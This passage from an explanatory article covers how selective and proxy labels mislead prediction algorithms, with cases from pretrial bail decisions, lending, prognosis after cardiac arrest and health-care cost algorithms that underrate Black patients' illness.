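The algorithm does better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. Both do better than detaining 20 of the 90 at random, which would leave about 19 missed dates. The comparison is fair even if the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, because it uses what the defendants actually did.

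Contraction can test an algorithm only at release rates below the lenient judge's. When the algorithm detains someone whom a judge released, the researcher can subtract the recorded outcome. But the researcher has no outcome to add when the algorithm releases someone whom a judge detained, because that person never had the chance to miss court. Contraction also leaves the lenient judge's 10 detentions in place, so part of the algorithm's apparent success could come from that judge's skill in identifying the riskiest defendants.

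Releasing more defendants is the direct way to learn how they would behave. Kentucky introduced automatic release without bail for people arrested for low-level offenses. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the program cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised the rate of missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Some of the increase in missed dates may have come from people who would otherwise have paid bail and now had no money at stake. The results also provide little evidence about defendants charged with serious crimes, whom the program did not cover.

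### The New York study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm. It uses data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. According to the 2017 working paper, state law required the city's judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, so "crime" in the main New York results means missing court.

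The algorithm predicted that the riskiest 1% of defendants would miss court 62.6% of the time, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Those released missed court 56.3% of the time. This is somewhat below the prediction, so the judges may have used information the algorithm lacked to pick out safer defendants, but the ones they released were still risky.

The judges may instead have known the risk and accepted it. If so, a stricter judge who ranks defendants by risk should first detain the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. Kleinberg and colleagues divided judges into fifths by leniency and found that this did not happen. The second most lenient fifth could have made all of the detentions it added, compared with the most lenient fifth, among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

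The logic of contraction can also be used to measure the effect of this misranking. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges detained an additional 13 percent of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 percent. If they had detained people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by detaining an additional 6.3 percent, or a 32.9 percent reduction by detaining the full 13 percent. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at screening out bad risks, which would have made the algorithm look better than it was, and found that they were not.

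The study's headline figures come from a separate simulation in which the algorithm ranks all defendants from the beginning. Kleinberg and colleagues report that this could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The simulation has to impute outcomes for the people it releases whom judges had jailed, and it assumes that the algorithm's ranking is followed in every case. These figures are therefore less secure than the finding about misranking, although the results stayed qualitatively similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges know.

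Further evidence suggests that the judges' private information did not help them much on average. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict judges' decisions from the recorded facts, without anything the judges saw in the courtroom. Releasing defendants in the order the model predicted judges would release them produced better results than the judges' real decisions. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, seems to have added more noise than information. Results were broadly similar in a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants.

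### Judges who override an algorithm

A few judges may have useful information even if the average judge does not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. For each judge, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had made every decision while releasing the same share of defendants as that judge. Misconduct included missed court dates and new arrests, though an arrest is only a proxy for an offense.

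The estimate depends on the unobserved outcomes of defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judges detained, so Angelova and colleagues extrapolated across judges, as Arnold and colleagues did. They did this separately for a range of risk-score cutoffs. The results were similar when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient real judge and put bounds on the outcomes of the remaining defendants.

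On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random whom to override.

Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, and for similar-looking defendants, so they probably did better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the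 better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These results complicate the case for imputation. If a judge's private information is mostly noise, the defendants the judge detained probably resemble released defendants with the same records, and imputing their outcomes does little harm. But this isn't true of the best 10% of judges, whose detained defendants are likely to be riskier than their records suggest. A developer who pooled all the judges' data would have no simple way to tell which detentions were based on useful private information and which on noise.

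### Aims other than the predicted outcome

A judge can depart from an algorithm's ranking without making a bad prediction. The judge may care more about violence than about missed court dates, or may be reluctant to jail a teenager. Such decisions would look like errors when compared with the predictions of an algorithm trained to predict missed dates.

Kleinberg and colleagues respond by checking other outcomes that judges might care about. In their simulation, ranking defendants by the risk of missing court also reduced every other category of crime, including violent crime. Training the algorithm directly on the most serious crimes (murder, rape and robbery) could have reduced those by 57.3% without jailing more people. They also found that the algorithm could keep its gains while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed.

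An algorithm can have a smaller racial gap than the judges and still have a considerable one. Arnold and colleagues estimated that a machine learning algorithm for New York would recommend release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, even though race was not among its inputs. They imagined the supremely lenient judge because the estimate also depends on the outcomes of detained defendants. A comparison restricted to released defendants could have given a different answer.

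Angelova and colleagues respond to the objection by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge isn't counted as making mistakes merely for being more lenient. They also point out that the law in the city they studied forbids judges to pursue aims other than preventing misconduct, though judges may not obey it. They found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and for defendants of different races, ages and education levels.

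In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) treats the judge's aims as unknown and asks whether *any* aims could explain the decisions. He proves that the answer is always yes, so no mistake can be detected, if every characteristic of a defendant may matter to the judge for its own sake or if the missing outcomes may take any value. The test therefore requires both bounds on the missing outcomes, which come from lenient judges, and an assumption about which characteristics may matter in themselves. For example, the assumption might allow a judge to be more lenient toward young defendants whatever their risk, but allow a record of missed court dates to matter only because it predicts more of them.

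Under these restrictions, a judge with accurate beliefs applies a single risk threshold to all defendants who share, for example, a race and age group, releasing everyone below it and detaining everyone above it. Suppose that within one such group, the defendants a judge releases despite long records miss court 40% of the time, while those the judge detains despite short records would have missed it at most 30% of the time. No single threshold can produce this pattern, whatever the judge saw in the courtroom.

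Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases and found that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes. These judges mainly responded too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. The figure is a minimum because a judge can pass the test and still make mistakes. It is a share of judges, so Courthouse News was wrong to report that an algorithm would be 20% more accurate. The data end in 2013, and New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

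Rambachan also argues that the earlier New York study needed stronger assumptions than his. That study pooled all judges and compared them with one algorithm, so it could draw conclusions about their decision-making only if they all had the same aims and equally good private information. His test lets both vary from judge to judge.

Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that the test still has a gap, because some facts missing from the data may affect both a defendant's risk and the harm of detention. For instance, a single parent with no childcare may be more likely to miss court, and jailing that parent may also do more harm. A judge who releases such parents could fail the test without having misjudged anyone's risk. The findings held up when Rambachan and Ludwig varied their assumptions about which recorded characteristics judges care about, but this check cannot rule out that judges care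 about an unrecorded characteristic.

When Courthouse News asked her about the study, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil raised the broader objection that when to jail people before trial is a philosophical and political question on which people disagree. Rambachan's own results support part of this. He scored decisions by a weighted total of missed court dates and detentions, using the least favorable values for the unseen outcomes. Replacing judges with an algorithm only where they made clear mistakes, at the extremes of predicted risk, never made this total worse and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them entirely made it up to 25% worse under some weightings. Whether full automation helps therefore depends partly on how much weight a missed court date gets relative to a detention, and data on outcomes cannot determine that weight.

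### What can be proved without assumptions about selection

Rambachan's impossibility result concerns what can be inferred about judges. Researchers can sometimes still prove that one algorithm is better than another without assuming anything about whom the judges released.

In the first example, the rate of missed dates was between 14% and 44%. Suppose an existing algorithm recommends detaining all 100 defendants, and an error means either detaining someone who would have appeared or releasing someone who would not have. Detaining everyone produces at least 56 errors, because at least 56 people would have appeared, while releasing everyone produces at most 44. An algorithm that recommends releasing everyone is therefore more accurate, whatever the 30 unobserved people would have done.

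This certainty depends on how the errors are weighed. If a missed court date counts twice as much as an unnecessary detention, release is better only when the rate is below one third. The range of 14% to 44% includes values above and below that threshold, so the data no longer show whether release is better.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this reasoning to accuracy and fairness together. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups, and fairness by how close the groups' rates of favorable decisions are. They give a test of whether an existing algorithm could achieve the best available trade-off under at least one way of filling in the missing labels. If it could not, they construct one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, however the labels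 are filled in.

This could be useful in a legal dispute. Under US employment law, for example, a case can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer equally well. An employer could not defend its existing algorithm by pointing out that the performance of rejected applicants is unknown. But the guarantee applies only to these measures of accuracy and fairness. For other measures, Liu and colleagues return to the assumption that labels are missing at random, which allows them to estimate the best trade-offs exactly. They have not yet applied either approach to real cases.

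### A model that selects its own training data

So far, people's decisions have determined which labels exist. Once a court or bank follows a model's recommendations, the model's errors affect the data used to train the next model.

Retraining corrects a model that wrongly rates a group as low-risk, because the court releases the group's members and many of them miss court. But if the model wrongly rates a group as high-risk, the court detains its members and records no outcomes for them. The next model is then trained without evidence of the mistake, and the court can go on detaining the group indefinitely.

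*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) illustrates an extreme case of this with a simple example, which is easiest to follow as a lending decision. Of the applicants, 10% are type A and 90% are type B, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. At 0, the model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for both types, and the higher the number, the more it favors A over B.

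If the bank could see every applicant's outcome, training would set the number to 0, because favoring A means underrating the much larger group of good borrowers. Suppose instead that the first model starts slightly above 0. The bank then lends only to type A, and all of them repay. A model retrained on these loans alone fits best when it favors A as strongly as possible, so one round of retraining moves the number to its maximum, as far from the right answer as it can go. The model's predictions on actual loans nevertheless look more accurate than before.

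The example is artificial, since the model cannot represent the possibility that everyone repays. It shows that retraining on accepted cases can fail completely, but not that it usually does. The applicants in the example stay the same, so the failure does not depend on people changing their behavior in response to the model, as they do when a forecast causes a bank run.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a training method that uses bounds like those for the 30 detained defendants. For each rejected loan applicant, the developer specifies a range for the probability of repayment. Training uses the real outcomes for accepted applicants and a pessimistic estimate of the loss within that range for rejected ones. They prove a limit on how far the result of one round of this training can be from the result of training on all the outcomes. The limit shrinks as the bank accepts more people or the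 developer narrows the ranges.

The range from 0 to 1 is always valid but gives only a weak guarantee, so a developer needs other information to get a stronger one. Outcomes from people whom earlier models accepted can provide that information if repayment rates change only gradually as the bank changes its model. In a lending simulation, the repaired method performed almost as well as a model retrained on every applicant's outcome.

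## Predicting recovery from coma when treatment is withdrawn

A bank can learn about the applicants it rejects by lending to a few of them and accepting some bad loans, but doctors cannot so easily test their predictions about patients they expect never to wake. More than 150,000 Americans a year enter a hospital after someone restarts their heart, and many are in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. Intensive care keeps them alive while doctors judge whether they can wake. When doctors think a patient cannot wake, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

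Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that doctors treating coma patients get reliable feedback only when they predict recovery. If they expect a patient to recover and continue treatment, they will see their mistake when the patient fails to wake. If they wrongly expect a patient never to wake and withdraw treatment, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. Even correct predictions that a patient would never wake are no evidence of accuracy, because nobody can tell them apart from the mistakes. Mertens and colleagues call all predictions that lead doctors to withdraw treatment self-fulfilling prophecies, whether or not the patient would have died anyway.

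A new test can repeat an old test's mistakes and still appear accurate. Suppose an established test wrongly indicates that a patient will never wake, and doctors withdraw treatment. Researchers evaluating a new test on the same patient will record a death, so they will count the new test as right if it makes the same mistake and wrong if it correctly predicts recovery. Withholding the new test's results from the treating doctors stops it from causing withdrawals, but doesn't prevent this problem. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported withholding results.

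### Counting deaths as failed recoveries

Most research on recovery after cardiac arrest has assumed that every patient who died after treatment was withdrawn would have had a poor outcome anyway. A model trained on labels based on this assumption partly learns which patients doctors in the past judged unlikely to recover.

Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain scan result would wake if doctors kept treating them. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of every 100 such patients, with no way of telling which ones would wake. Of the 20 who stay on treatment, 2 wake, so a model that counts the 80 deaths as failed recoveries puts the chance at 2%. In general,

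recorded recovery rate = true chance × share of patients kept on treatment

If doctors withdraw treatment from 95 of the next 100 patients because of the 2% figure, the recorded rate falls to 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold that doctors often use when deciding whether to continue. They may then withdraw treatment from everyone with this scan result. Nobody would wake, so a prediction of 0% would be perfectly accurate.

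These labels correctly record who left the hospital awake under current practice. But the family wants to know what would happen if treatment continued, and an unknown number of the labels are wrong for that question.

Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, compared two models on 1,254 comatose patients. One counted deaths after treatment was withdrawn as failures to wake. The other used each patient's data up to the withdrawal and treated later outcomes as unknown, which statisticians call censoring. The model that counted deaths as failures was systematically more pessimistic about patients who were likely to have treatment withdrawn. One would expect this pattern from a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the comparison can't show which model was closer to the truth. Censoring has its own weakness because it assumes, like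 imputation for detained defendants, that the unseen outcomes are missing at random.

*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023), a review, notes that withdrawing treatment, even when right at the time, can become a self-fulfilling prophecy as medicine improves. If a new drug could save patients who were once beyond help, a model could not learn this from records in which all such patients die after withdrawal.

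### Harmful models that pass their tests

A hospital might monitor a model's accuracy once doctors start using it, hoping to detect harm. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who recovered higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly gets 1.

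van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises. Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate, and stops treating patients with a poor predicted survival, who are those with fast-growing tumors. However, fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

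In an invented example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumors and a 60% chance of surviving six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumors and a 40% chance with radiotherapy but 20% without. The new policy halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumors, which widens the gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71.

The proof covers a simple case where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic. This case is enough to show that a good AUROC after deployment does not prove that a model is safe. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed patients' outcomes, so it was of no use for treatment decisions.

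### Ten ways to fill in the labels

In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) introduced the term "label indeterminacy" for situations in which some labels are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose among methods for filling them in. They studied 2,676 patients from one American hospital. They knew the outcomes of 1,026, who either recovered or failed to recover despite full treatment. The other 1,650 (61.7%) had unknowable labels.

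Schoeffer and colleagues had rare information about most of the patients with unknown outcomes. For each of these patients, three specialists from an international panel of 38 had separately estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the unknown outcomes. Seven of the models appear below, with the share of patients with unknown outcomes to whom each gave a chance of recovery of 1% or less.

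| What the method does with unknown outcomes | What it assumes | Given 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | Patients with known outcomes are representative | 30.1% |
| Leaves them out, but gives more weight to known patients who resemble them | The records contain everything that affects both withdrawal and recovery, and every kind of patient sometimes stays on treatment | 31.0% |
| Counts them all as failed recoveries | Doctors never withdrew treatment by mistake | 52.0% |
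| Copies the outcome of the most similar known patient | Patients with similar records have similar prospects | 23.4% |
| Uses the average of the three experts | Averaging the experts' opinions is meaningful | 6.9% |
| Uses the most optimistic expert | That expert is right | 0.6% |
| Uses the experts only where all three say 1% or less | Experts are right when they agree | 43.9% |

Some of these assumptions are impossible to check, and others are known to be false. Decisions to withdraw treatment depend partly on what relatives tell the doctors, which the records omit, and doctors almost never continue treating patients with certain signs. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Giving those outcomes no weight at all is the method in the table's first row, and it would exclude more than 60% of these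 patients.

A developer would normally choose among the ten models by testing them on patients with known outcomes, where their AUROCs were almost identical (0.921 to 0.927). But for 323 of the patients with unknown outcomes (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. For one patient, the model based on the most optimistic expert gave a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied the most similar patient gave less than 5%. For another patient, the copying model gave the higher chance. Recalibrating the models would not remove these disagreements, since 74 patients were in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's.

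The 19.6% depends on which methods one considers credible. In 202 of the 323 cases, the model that assumed every withdrawal was correct gave 1% or less and the copying model gave more than 10%. Leaving out unknown outcomes and averaging the experts put only two patients on opposite sides of these limits. The extreme methods may therefore cause most of the conflict, but the assumption that withdrawals are correct is standard in medical research and can't be dismissed. The count also misses large disagreements that don't meet both limits, such as 3% against 40%.

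The expert-based figures depend on another arbitrary choice. The experts picked ranges such as "1% to 5%", and Schoeffer and colleagues used the top of each range as the label. This raises the predictions and probably partly explains why so few patients fell below 1% under the expert average.

### What the experts could and could not know

The expert opinions come from Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. Groups of three or four experts met by video to review each case, including the original brain scans, and could ask questions before each gave a separate estimate. The work took 1,032 expert-hours.

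At least one expert gave a 1% or greater chance of recovery to 913 of the 1,431 patients whose prospects were uncertain (63.8%). This does not mean that most of them would have lived, because only 14.2% had an expert who put the chance at 10% or more, and a larger panel is more likely to include someone whose estimate reaches any given threshold. The experts' disagreement is more telling, because in 47.9% of cases some put the chance below 1% and others put it at 1% or more, so the prognosis a family received could have depended on which specialist was on duty.

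Elmer and colleagues tested the experts in two ways. They showed 34 cases to the same experts again at least a year later, and the typical answer did not change. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts the outcome, and no expert put any of these patients' chance of recovery below the 25% to 50% range. So the experts are consistent and can recognize patients with good prospects. But the hard decisions concern patients whose chance may be 0.5% or 5%, and there were no outcomes to check those estimates against.

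The experts may also share a bias toward pessimism. They knew that the patients with uncertain prospects had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken prognoses. Their estimates are opinions about an outcome that nobody observed, and a model trained on them may reproduce their pessimism even if it ignores the withdrawals.

### Adding expert opinion to the loss

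Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, keep the two kinds of evidence apart. They call 1,068 patients with known outcomes "certain" and 1,429 others "uncertain". They train a neural network to minimize

(average log loss on certain patients) + λ × (average of (f(x) − e)² on uncertain patients)

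where f(x) is the predicted chance of recovery and e is the average expert estimate. A larger λ pulls the predictions for uncertain patients toward the experts. A separate weight, ω, makes certain patients with poor outcomes count for more in the log loss.

They then evaluate predictions for the certain patients by AUROC and Brier score, and predictions for the uncertain patients by their average gap from the experts' estimates.

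| Model | AUROC, certain | Brier score, certain | Gap from experts, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert opinion (ω = 1, λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use (ω = 8, λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use (ω = 32, λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models perform equally well by AUROC. However, the model that doesn't use expert opinion typically differs from the experts by 41 percentage points on patients with uncertain outcomes. The model that uses expert opinion strongly has a worse Brier score on patients with certain outcomes than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everyone.

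The AUROC misses this because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. The weight ω shows how far probabilities can move without changing that order. If a patient's true chance of recovery is p, the weighted log loss is lowest not at p but at

p / (p + ω(1 − p))

With ω = 32, a patient with a 90% chance of recovery gets a prediction of 22%, and one with a 50% chance gets 3%, so their ranking doesn't change. Part of the apparent agreement with the experts therefore comes from lowering every prediction, and Shen and colleagues confirm that raising ω alone moves predictions closer to the experts' estimates. Since most of those estimates were 1% or less, a model can get close to them by predicting almost no chance of recovery for everyone. At strong settings, predictions fell sharply even for patients whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance.

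Shen and colleagues present the conflict between the two groups of patients as a trade-off that developers must settle openly. Whether it can be avoided depends on its cause. The models used only a few early facts, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, so they had to give the same prediction to any two patients who matched on them. Doctors may have kept treating one of the two because of real signs of recovery that these facts omit. If so, better inputs would let a model agree with the experts on patients whose outcomes are uncertain and still be accurate on those whose outcomes are certain. But if the doctors and the experts are both too pessimistic, moving toward the experts makes the predictions less accurate. The data fit either explanation, and Shen and colleagues state that closer agreement does not mean a more accurate prediction.

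Shen and colleagues and Schoeffer and colleagues used the same expert panel and largely the same patients, and Jonathan Elmer, who led the panel study, co-wrote both papers. The later study therefore does not independently confirm the earlier one. The patient counts differ because the two studies used different selection rules. Shen and colleagues reran the ten labeling methods with other kinds of model and again found similar AUROCs but very different predictions, so the result does not depend on one algorithm. It could still depend on one hospital's practices or on errors that the 38 experts share.

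The two studies also describe the unknown cases differently. Schoeffer and colleagues treat them all as withdrawals, whereas Shen and colleagues count 867 withdrawals and 562 patients who died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Doctors may have quietly held back some treatments from those 562, but some would probably have died even with full treatment.

### Hospitals that continue treatment

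The most direct remedy is to study patients whose doctors did not withdraw treatment. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after 72 hours and remained on treatment for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 of them (32.7%) had a good outcome, meaning at most moderate disability. No patient with two or more unfavorable test results within 14 days had a good outcome.

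That is encouraging for doctors who combine tests, but 33 recoveries are too few to establish a very low error rate. A combination of tests that wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 8% of recoverable patients would still show no errors in a sample of 33 about one time in 16. The researchers had to exclude another 39 patients because their doctors had withdrawn treatment early. Counting all 39 as poor outcomes would lower the rate of good outcomes to 24%, and counting them all as recoveries would raise it to 51%. The higher figure is unlikely because the excluded patients' test results looked at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly.

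Researchers cannot simply ask more hospitals to continue treatment. Mertens and colleagues argue that treating a patient only to test a grim prediction risks the outcome the family wanted to avoid, such as survival without an acceptable quality of life. Some studies instead use patients in countries where law or custom prevents withdrawal. Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die, so their predictions can still be self-fulfilling, though more slowly.

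### Waiting longer before withdrawal

Under medical guidelines, doctors should wait at least 72 hours before making a prognosis, partly because sedatives can keep a recovering patient unconscious. Many patients wake within that time, so their outcomes can be observed and used as labels, but others take longer. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* reports that 9.4% of patients who were comatose at 72 hours later woke, and cites a French study that found 12%. In *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management*, late awakeners made up a third of all patients with good outcomes, although early examinations could not distinguish them from patients with irreversible injury.

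The protocol of a current trial, *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, does not allow doctors to withdraw treatment on neurological grounds alone before 72 hours. Ordinary practice is less strict, and in the panel study a quarter of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the arrest. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was still unclear.

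Waiting reduces the number of missing labels but doesn't eliminate them, because doctors will still withdraw treatment from many patients later. It also takes up intensive care beds and prolongs the family's uncertainty. Some families would choose withdrawal even if the patient had a fair chance of waking, because of how the patient would have to live afterward, so a better prediction would help them decide but would not be enough to settle the decision.

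### Reporting a range or predicting something else

Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers report every labeling method they tried, the assumptions behind it, and how the predictions differ. Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues (2026), in *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article*, discuss a clinical trial reanalysis that took a similar approach. The trial compared two heart-rhythm drugs with a placebo, and doctors withdrew treatment from about 14% of patients in each drug group and 10.8% in the placebo group. Neither drug improved survival significantly when deaths after withdrawal were counted as deaths. The estimated benefits were consistently larger under other assumptions about what would have happened without withdrawal, especially for one of the drugs, amiodarone.

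A range may be too wide to help with an individual patient. In the panel study's hospital, the share of patients with good outcomes is 26% if all the uncertain patients would have done badly and 86% if all of them would have done well. A range across ten labeling methods is narrower, but it may not contain the true value, and a developer can shrink it by leaving out methods that widen it.

Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest predicting something that people can observe, such as how experts would judge a case or whether they would disagree. Developers could test such a model against new expert reviews, and doctors could use a warning of likely disagreement as a reason to wait or seek a second opinion. But a busy doctor might mistake "experts would say 1%" for "the chance is 1%". The reviews are also expensive, and hospitals would have to repeat them as treatments improve.

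## Health care costs used as a stand-in for illness

Doctors can measure how ill a living patient is, whereas no one can find out whether a patient who died after treatment was withdrawn would have woken. But measuring illness in millions of people is expensive, and insurers already have records of what each person's care cost. Developers in this position often use a proxy label, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

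Many US health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used.

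The algorithm's inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The health system in the study automatically identified patients for its program if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

### Equal costs and unequal illness

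Obermeyer and colleagues had medical records as well as bills for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital, so they could compare each score with how ill the patient was in the year the score was meant to predict. They measured illness mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. At the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

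The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the average Black patient's care cost $1,801 less per year than the average white patient's. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that some doctors treat them differently.

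In a hypothetical example, each chronic condition leads to $5,000 of spending a year for a white patient and $4,000 for a Black patient. An algorithm predicts costs perfectly and selects everyone with predicted costs of $20,000 or more. White patients qualify with four conditions, but Black patients need five. Removing race from the inputs does not prevent this, because last year's bills already reflect the lower spending on Black patients.

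A test of the algorithm's accuracy on cost would have found little wrong. Among patients with the median score, actual costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among those in the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. As with the missed diagnoses, a held-out test shares the faults of its labels, but here the labels recorded costs correctly. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an early abstract of the study, attributes the problem to the choice of label rather than its measurement, so cleaner data would not have helped.

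The researchers found the problem only when they compared the scores with a measure of illness that was not based on spending. This measure counts chronic conditions only if a doctor has diagnosed them, and patients who get less care probably have more undiagnosed illness, so the true gap may be larger. Blood tests, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, showed a gap in the same direction, but results exist only for patients whom someone decided to test.

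Obermeyer and colleagues then used a simulation to estimate how much the gap affected access to the program. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation's result measures the disparity more than it predicts what a better algorithm would do. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance. It also moved only Black patients above the cutoff, though some white patients below it were presumably sicker than some above it.

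### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained a more realistic estimate by training three models on the same hospital's data, changing only the labels. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
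| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, so a developer could have defended any of them. But the choice of label could nearly double the share of Black patients in the top group.

Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

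The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Since the inputs and training process stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity. It doesn't show that patients became healthier, which would require following them after the change.

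Cost was a reasonable label, since sicker patients cost more on average and these programs exist partly to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs would therefore have been a better label, even for an insurer interested only in its total spending.

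None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the program. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and measuring illness more accurately would not test that assumption.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a general test for models whose real target nobody can observe. The test applies an idea from psychology, where a measure has discriminant validity if it does not mainly capture something else. For example, a depression questionnaire lacks discriminant validity if it predicts anxiety as well as it predicts depression.

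1. Choose one or more acceptable proxies for the target, and one outcome that the model should not be predicting, such as race.
2. Convert the model's scores into probabilities separately for each outcome, using held-out data.
3. Calculate the loss for each person on each outcome.
4. Test whether the loss on the forbidden outcome is higher than on the acceptable ones by more than chance would explain.

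The test starts by assuming that the model predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as an acceptable one. The model passes only if the data give strong evidence against this assumption. A failure is inconclusive because there may be too little data.

Coston tried the test on a model that uses law students' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but not when it was race. For 91% of students, the loss was lower for race than for any of the three acceptable proxies. A version trained to hide race also failed.

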